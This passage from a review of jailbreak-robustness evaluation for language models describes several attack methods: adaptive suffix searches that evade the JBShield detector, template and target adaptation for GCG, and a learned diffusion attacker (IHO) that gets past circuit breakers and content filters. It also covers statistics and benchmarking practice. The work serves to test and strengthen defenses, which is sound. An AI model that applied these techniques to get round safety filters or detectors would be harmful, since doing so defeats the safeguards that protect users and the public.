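Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tested three attack objectives of their own on the same model. When the objective was to suppress the refusal direction, only 6.1% of the resulting suffixes both got past the detector and obtained harmful help. The success rate was 50.0% when the objective was to lower the harmful-content score, and up to 53.4% when the two were combined. JBShield flags a prompt only if both of its scores are high, so lowering one was enough to evade it. The version of JBShield that also adjusts the model's activations did better, but the combined attack still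 succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

These percentages exclude requests for which the search found no suffix. The search found suffixes for 94 of 100 requests when it only lowered the harmful-content score, and for 88 when it also suppressed refusal. Counted over all 100 requests, each version succeeded on about 47, so suppressing refusal added little. The main weakness was the detector's design.

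### Adapting to a model's training

Ordinary alignment training adds no separate filter or detector that an attack must get around. The first step in adapting an attack is to compute new suffixes on the finished model, but training may also have changed the model's behavior in ways that the standard objective does not capture. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, an attack can fail even when the search finds the best possible value.

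Attackers can adapt the prompt template to the target model. Andriushchenko and colleagues' usual template never worked on GPT-4o by itself, and adding random search barely helped. A template written for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests without random search. An evaluator who tried only the first template would have found GPT-4o almost perfectly robust.

The attack's target opening should also suit the answers the model is likely to give. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the prompt for R2D2, they also changed the target word, because a harmful answer would now begin differently. For a model trained to recover from a harmful opening, like the one Qi and colleagues made, the probability of an agreeable opening is an inconsistent loss, because raising it does not necessarily make a full harmful answer more likely.

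An attack has to account for decoding if the model picks its words at random or filters its own candidate answers. Athalye and colleagues overcame similar randomness in a defense that randomly resized and padded images. They averaged the gradient over a sample of the variations, which lowered accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The defense's inventors had called an attack on all the possible variations computationally impossible. For a chat model, the equivalent is to look for suffixes that work across many sampled answers. The attack's objective also has to include any filter on those answers, such as SafeBeam, and any safety verdict that the model gives before answering, as in *Beyond Safe Data*.

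A fair comparison also requires attacking the earlier model with the same effort. If a team spends weeks fitting an attack to the newly trained model but runs default GCG on the old one, it could conclude that the training made the model easier to jailbreak even when the training helped.

### Are these attackers realistic?

Most people who attack a commercial chatbot can't see its weights or gradients, so a white-box test may exaggerate the danger. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues partly agree, saying that a defense meant for security should have a threat model that describes a realistic attacker, and that an attack outside it doesn't count as breaking the defense. But they also apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The system can still rely on a secret key, since a leaked key is easy to replace, but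 a model's weights are not.

Attackers using only the public interface also jailbroke closed models. OpenAI's interface showed some output probabilities, which was enough for random search. Anthropic's did not, so Andriushchenko and colleagues tried suffixes computed on GPT-4. These succeeded on 100% of requests for Claude 3 Sonnet but on none for Claude 3 Opus or Claude 2.1, which failed only when the researchers used a feature that let them write the start of the model's answer. A developer can remove such a feature, and OpenAI had already disabled two earlier attacks by changing what its interface revealed. Restricting the interface therefore protects closed models, though not models with public weights, but it doesn't show whether alignment training made a model more robust.

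A second objection is that every model fails if the attacker can search for long enough. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept defenses that rely on an attack needing an infeasible amount of computation, as in cryptography, but a day on a cluster of graphics processors is feasible.

This objection is stronger for language models than for image classifiers. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original, and an adversarially trained classifier can keep much of its accuracy within that limit however long the attacker searches. A jailbreak can be any text, so there is no natural limit within which a model could be fully robust. Tests of language models have to set a limit, such as a maximum prompt length or number of queries, and the result depends on the limit chosen.

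A third objection is that making attacks harder is valuable even if they eventually succeed. Athalye and colleagues reject this when the difference is small, arguing that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. But larger differences could matter to a real attacker. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, even though their own attacks got past all four filters they tested.

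Derya and Sunar provide a rare measurement of how much a defense adds to an attacker's work. They propose a replacement for JBShield that checks activations at several layers, and their best adaptive attack on it succeeded on 7% of requests. They report that this attack took an average of 514.5 steps, 13 times the 39.6 steps that their attack on JBShield took. But the 39.6 average seems to leave out the 12 requests for which the search found no suffix. If each of those used its full allowance of 600 steps, the JBShield average was about 107, and attacking the new defense took only about five times as many steps per request.

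The number of steps per successful jailbreak rose much more. Attacks on JBShield took 107 steps per request and succeeded 47 times in 100, which works out to about 230 steps per jailbreak. Attacks on the replacement took 514.5 steps per request and succeeded 7% of the time, or about 7,350 steps per jailbreak, roughly 30 times as many. That would be a substantial gain if it held up, but the result comes from one model, and the people who built the defense designed the attacks, as was also the case in JBShield's original adaptive tests.

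## What a sound robustness test requires

A shared test leaves fewer choices to people testing their own defense. It can specify the harmful requests, the attacks, the judge, the number of attempts and the computation an attacker may use, though the best-known tests leave some of these unspecified.

### Shared benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2024 became the usual reference points. HarmBench pairs its classifier with a set of requests, and Chen and colleagues count 18 attacks and 33 models in its evaluation. JailbreakBench has a smaller set of 100 harmful requests and its own judge. Both also tried to standardize attack code.

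Standardized testing did not become common practice immediately. In November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran *HarmBench* and four other safety benchmarks on 24 models for *HELM Safety*, because most developers reported results on only a few benchmarks they had chosen themselves. They cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used 12 to evaluate leading models.

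*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many researchers still write their own attack code because the shared toolkits are inflexible and hard to debug. The toolkits also contain errors. Even *HarmBench*'s code often lets the search use special tokens that a chat user can't enter, so some of the attacks it finds would be impossible in practice.

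Public requests can also end up in training data, so the security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private. For each of 54 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards. In reports from November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Because the test items are private, outsiders can't check whether the requests are harmful.

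### Why language models have no AutoAttack

For image classifiers, researchers largely settled on AutoAttack, a standard attack that anyone can run against a new defense. This was easier for images because there is a limit on how far an attacker may change an image, and the attacker can usually compute a gradient through the whole defense. The correct label is also known, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded.

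Chat models have none of these advantages. GCG can't compute a gradient through a separate filter that simply blocks a message, even with full access to the model's weights.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, June 2026) proposed a method to fill the gap, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). IHO trains a second language model to write the attacks. This attacker is a diffusion model, which starts with blank tokens and fills them in gradually, in any order. Given a harmful request, it writes 32-token prompts. The target answers them, and the StrongREJECT judge scores the answers. High-scoring and low-scoring prompts then form preference pairs, and DPO uses these to train the attacker to write more prompts like the high-scoring ones. The cycle repeats with the improved attacker. IHO needs only the target's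 answers, so it works on closed models and models with filters around them.

The researchers trained attackers on 60 JailbreakBench requests and tested them on the other 40. Every attack in the table could get up to 512 answers per request, and a single answer scoring above 0.8 counted as a success.

| Target | GCG | Best earlier attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 88% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 72% | 80% |
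| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 25% | 72% |
| … and a separate filter | can't run | 20% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 10% | 38% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B, continuous adversarial training | 0% | 45% | 53% |

With GCG, circuit breakers seem to lower the attack success rate on Llama 3 by 60 percentage points, but with IHO they lower it by 8, or three requests out of 40. Almost all of the defense's apparent benefit therefore depends on which attack is used. In the last two rows, IHO beats the best earlier attack by only about three requests, which could be chance.

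One of the researchers labeled a sample of high-scoring answers, without knowing which attack or defense had produced them, to see how far IHO had exploited the judge's mistakes. The automated judge had overstated success by up to 213%. The correction was largest for the circuit breaker model, so the benefit of circuit breakers is probably more than 8 points. IHO still did considerably better than the strongest competing attack after the correction.

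The method also worked on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind an undisclosed content filter. With 128 attempts per request, the best earlier attack had a success rate of 27.5%, compared with 85.0% for an attacker trained on GLM itself and 92.5% for one trained on Qwen2.5 32B. Limbach and colleagues had planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account even though they had a research grant for such work. They did not test Anthropic's models for similar reasons. The evidence therefore does not cover the most heavily defended systems.

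IHO is a plausible candidate for a standard attack, but it would need training on each new target, because an attacker trained on a weak model does badly against a strong one, and vice versa. No fixed attack would stay sufficient for long, since developers could train against IHO as R2D2's developers did against GCG. Beyer and colleagues note that R2D2 also resists other attacks that aim for the same target text, but not PAIR, which doesn't depend on that text. A standard attack would set a minimum for every paper, but papers would still need to follow it with an attack adapted by hand.

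### When two success rates measure different things

Researchers had reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures measured different things, because the researchers had generated one answer per request for GCG but 392 for their own attack. The researchers had drawn eight answers at each of 49 sampling settings, then used a scoring model to pick the most promising one.

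If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is 1%, that probability reaches 98% after 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repeated requests succeed without a jailbreak. They took 160 plain requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature (a setting that makes word choice more random). The success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had reached 88% with about as many attempts. The judges differed slightly, so the 5-point gap is approximate, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%. A paper that reports best-of-k results should also report results for plain requests repeated k times.

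The formula applies to one request at a time, so applying it to an average success rate can mislead. If 20% of single attempts succeed on average, ten attempts break 89% of requests when every request has the same 20% chance, but only 20% when a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do. Gray Swan's 1.4% for a single attempt could similarly mean that 50 attempts would succeed about half the time, or that retrying would hardly help. An evaluator has to save the result of every attempt to know which.

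Some requests aren't harmful. The same 160 requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Answering such a request raises the success rate but doesn't show that safety training failed.

Small software details can also change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several reasonable configurations. The success rate was 77% with Meta's own chat template and 85% with the default template from a popular library. Storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced it to 71%, and leaving out the system message reduced it to 47%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, mishandling a single space before the target text cut GCG's success by 28%. An error like that produces no warning and makes the model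 look safer.

Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can rank them wrongly. Suppose both models give harmful answers half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, so the reported rate of harmful answers is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found that the difference between their scores varied by up to 24% across four models, all derived from Mistral 7B.

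Papers also rarely give competing attacks the same compute budget. GCG's default settings require about 256,000 runs of the model per request, compared with about 60,000 for PAIR. This makes GCG look much more compute-intensive, but it often achieves much of its success early in the search. Beyer and colleagues recommend either fixing the budget and comparing success rates, or fixing the success rate and comparing the compute used.

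Commercial models are no easier to compare. Cisco's *proprietary problems* reports tests of 15 of them. For eight, the multi-turn attack success rate differed from the single-message rate by more than 15 points, higher for some and lower for others. GPT-5.4's rate was 2.74% for single messages and 24.68% for multi-turn conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was almost 45 points lower with reasoning turned on.

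### How many requests are enough

If a test has n independent requests and the success rate is p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At a success rate of 20%, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points with 40 requests and 2.0 with 400. If two models are tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them is 8.9 points with 40 requests each and 2.8 with 400. A fall from 20% to 10% on 40 requests could therefore easily be chance. Testing both models on the same requests usually reduces the error, because some requests are harder than others for every model.

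Published tests are often small. Beyer and colleagues list studies with 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, and note that a result of 75 successes out of 150 has a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. They also explain that small tests can be reasonable because attacks are expensive to run and a large enough effect is visible anyway. For example, 50 requests were enough to show that adaptive attacks could break nearly every model tested. Small tests are much less suitable for showing that one training method is a few percentage points better than another.

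The formula fails when no attack succeeds, because it then gives an error of zero. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing none in 299 independent prompts is 0.99^299, or about 5%. Finding no harmful answers in 299 prompts is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Similar evidence for a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 prompts, and no practical number would be enough for the rarest and most dangerous failures.

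Kaur's analysis also covers searches, where an attack is useful if it breaks weak models more often than strong ones. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones. If it fails on a new model, the odds that the model is strong go up ninefold, since the attack fails on 90% of strong models and 10% of weak ones. If it breaks 90% of both, a failure is no evidence either way, despite the high success rate. A failure is also no evidence if the attack breaks neither, as when a researcher runs GCG with settings too weak for any recent model. Before relying on a failed attack, researchers should confirm that it succeeds on a comparable model without the alignment training.

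### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures robustness by cost. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, such as role play and encodings, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. In July 2026, the researchers ran these attacks on the flagship models of four companies, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

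The testing ran in stages to save money. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in one of the five areas, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of all 72. An attack that passed the last stage was called a universal jailbreak, because an attacker could reuse it for almost any request in that area.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
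|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are lower bounds from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. All the costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they're better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

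A model with no universal jailbreak can still fail on single requests, as Fable 5 did in the red-team study described earlier. The counts in the table are also probably too low, because FAR.AI's automated judges missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks in a human-labeled sample. If that rate held across attacks, each would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% bar.

More importantly for incidental robustness, FAR.AI excluded all attacks that search against the live model, including GCG, because running one for each request would have cost too much. Its results cover only fixed prompts that someone could prepare in advance.

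Even fixed prompts can be enough to jailbreak a model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plainly worded harmful request they sent through DeepSeek's official interface. Three simple attacks then succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. One was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, and it worked unchanged.

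An older test gives the same model a much better score. The cloud company Ubicloud used JailbreakBench's PAIR and GCG attacks and scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 93.5 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 100. Opus's weights are closed, so at least the GCG suffixes used on it must have come from other models. A high score on this test mostly shows that the developers have kept up with attacks from 2023 and 2024.

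### What a deployed system can't show

The company behind a hosted chatbot can filter the model's inputs and outputs, and monitor its reasoning or internal activity as it writes. When an attack fails, an outsider often can't tell which part of the system stopped it. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results on their leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defenses, not to alignment training alone.

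The IHO experiments show how much a filter can lower an attack's success rate. PAIR, with its larger budget, succeeded on 85% of the held-out requests against Qwen2.5 7B. Adding a detector called PolyGuard cut that rate to 23% without any change to the model's training. IHO's success rate fell less, from 97% to 65%.

A successful attack on a deployed system is therefore stronger evidence about the model's training than a failed one. If the system gives harmful help, the model inside it must have written that help, so its training failed on that prompt. This is why DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results are informative. When an attack fails, the training may have played no part in stopping it.

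The same problem affects rankings that mix open and closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Closed models are tested through their developers' interfaces, while open models are run locally without safety classifiers. Running open models this way is a sensible imitation of a motivated attacker, who would switch off any filter they could, but a closed model may outrank an open one because of its filters.

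The index also combines the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered into one score, giving more weight to the first. A model could raise its score by refusing somewhat more requests of both kinds, so anyone studying the effect of training needs the two rates separately.

Developers could settle the question for their own models by testing two versions, one with alignment training and one without, both with every filter off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from FAR.AI, argues more generally that companies should report safety tests from both before and after they add their safeguards.

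### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a team wants to test whether DPO on safety data makes a chat model harder to jailbreak with optimized attacks than supervised fine-tuning on the same data does. Meade and colleagues had just one pair of models that differed only in training method, and both were small, with 1.3 billion parameters.

The team starts with an open model of about 8 billion parameters that has been trained to follow instructions but not for safety. It collects 5,000 harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. It trains five copies of the model on these pairs with DPO and another five to imitate the safe answers. Within each group, only the random seed differs. The team puts the same effort into tuning both methods and chooses settings at which the two groups refuse about the same share of plain harmful requests. Otherwise, a difference in how often they refuse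 under attack might only reflect a difference that was there without the attack.

The test needs several copies of the model in each group because training results vary. Suppose the success rates of copies trained in the same way have a standard deviation of 4 points, including the variation between searches. The difference between two single copies then has a standard error of √2 × 4, or 5.7 points. With five copies in each group, the standard error is 2.5 points. Adding more requests wouldn't remove this variation.

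For the test, the team sets aside 400 harmful requests from a source that contributed nothing to the training data, and another 100 for developing attacks. It then runs new searches directly on every copy:

- GCG, with several starting points and with target openings that suit each model's own way of answering
- random search combined with a hand-written prompt template
- a learned attacker such as IHO, trained separately for each copy
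- an adaptive attack, for which the team spends as many hours on the supervised models as on the DPO models

When an attack works on one group, the team also tries it on the other. The team runs the same attacks on the starting model, where they should nearly always succeed. If they don't, something is wrong with the attacks.

Each search has four checkpoints, and the team generates one answer at each. For GCG, the checkpoints could be at 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The other attacks get matching amounts of computation. A request counts as broken from the first checkpoint at which any attack obtains harmful help. A full GCG search takes about a million runs of the model per request, but it can stop once the request is broken.

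The judge that scores the final answers must be different from any judge used in the searches. People who don't know which model wrote each answer should also label several hundred answers from each group. Every copy should receive harmless requests, both with and without attack text.

Before running the test, the team writes down what would count as success. It might require a gap of at least 10 points at the largest budget, after correcting for judge errors, and a refusal rate on harmless requests no more than 2 points higher for the DPO models. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented average success rates.

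| GCG steps, or equivalent | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO, if the claim holds | DPO, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| 500 | 68% | 34% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 43% | 67% |
| 2,000 | 76% | 46% | 75% |

The two outcomes are identical at 250 steps, so a team that stopped there would report a 35-point improvement in either case. At 2,000 steps, the gap is 30 points in one outcome and 1 point in the other. With five copies per group, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 points, so the 30-point gap is clearly above the 10-point requirement and the 1-point gap is clearly below it.

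A gap of 8 points would be inconclusive, because the interval would run from 2 to 14, and the team would need more copies. The claim is refuted if the whole interval lies below 10 points at the largest budget. The team could then still make the weaker claim that DPO slowed these particular searches, since the DPO models needed about 1,000 steps to reach the success rate the others reached at 500. A better search could overturn that claim too.
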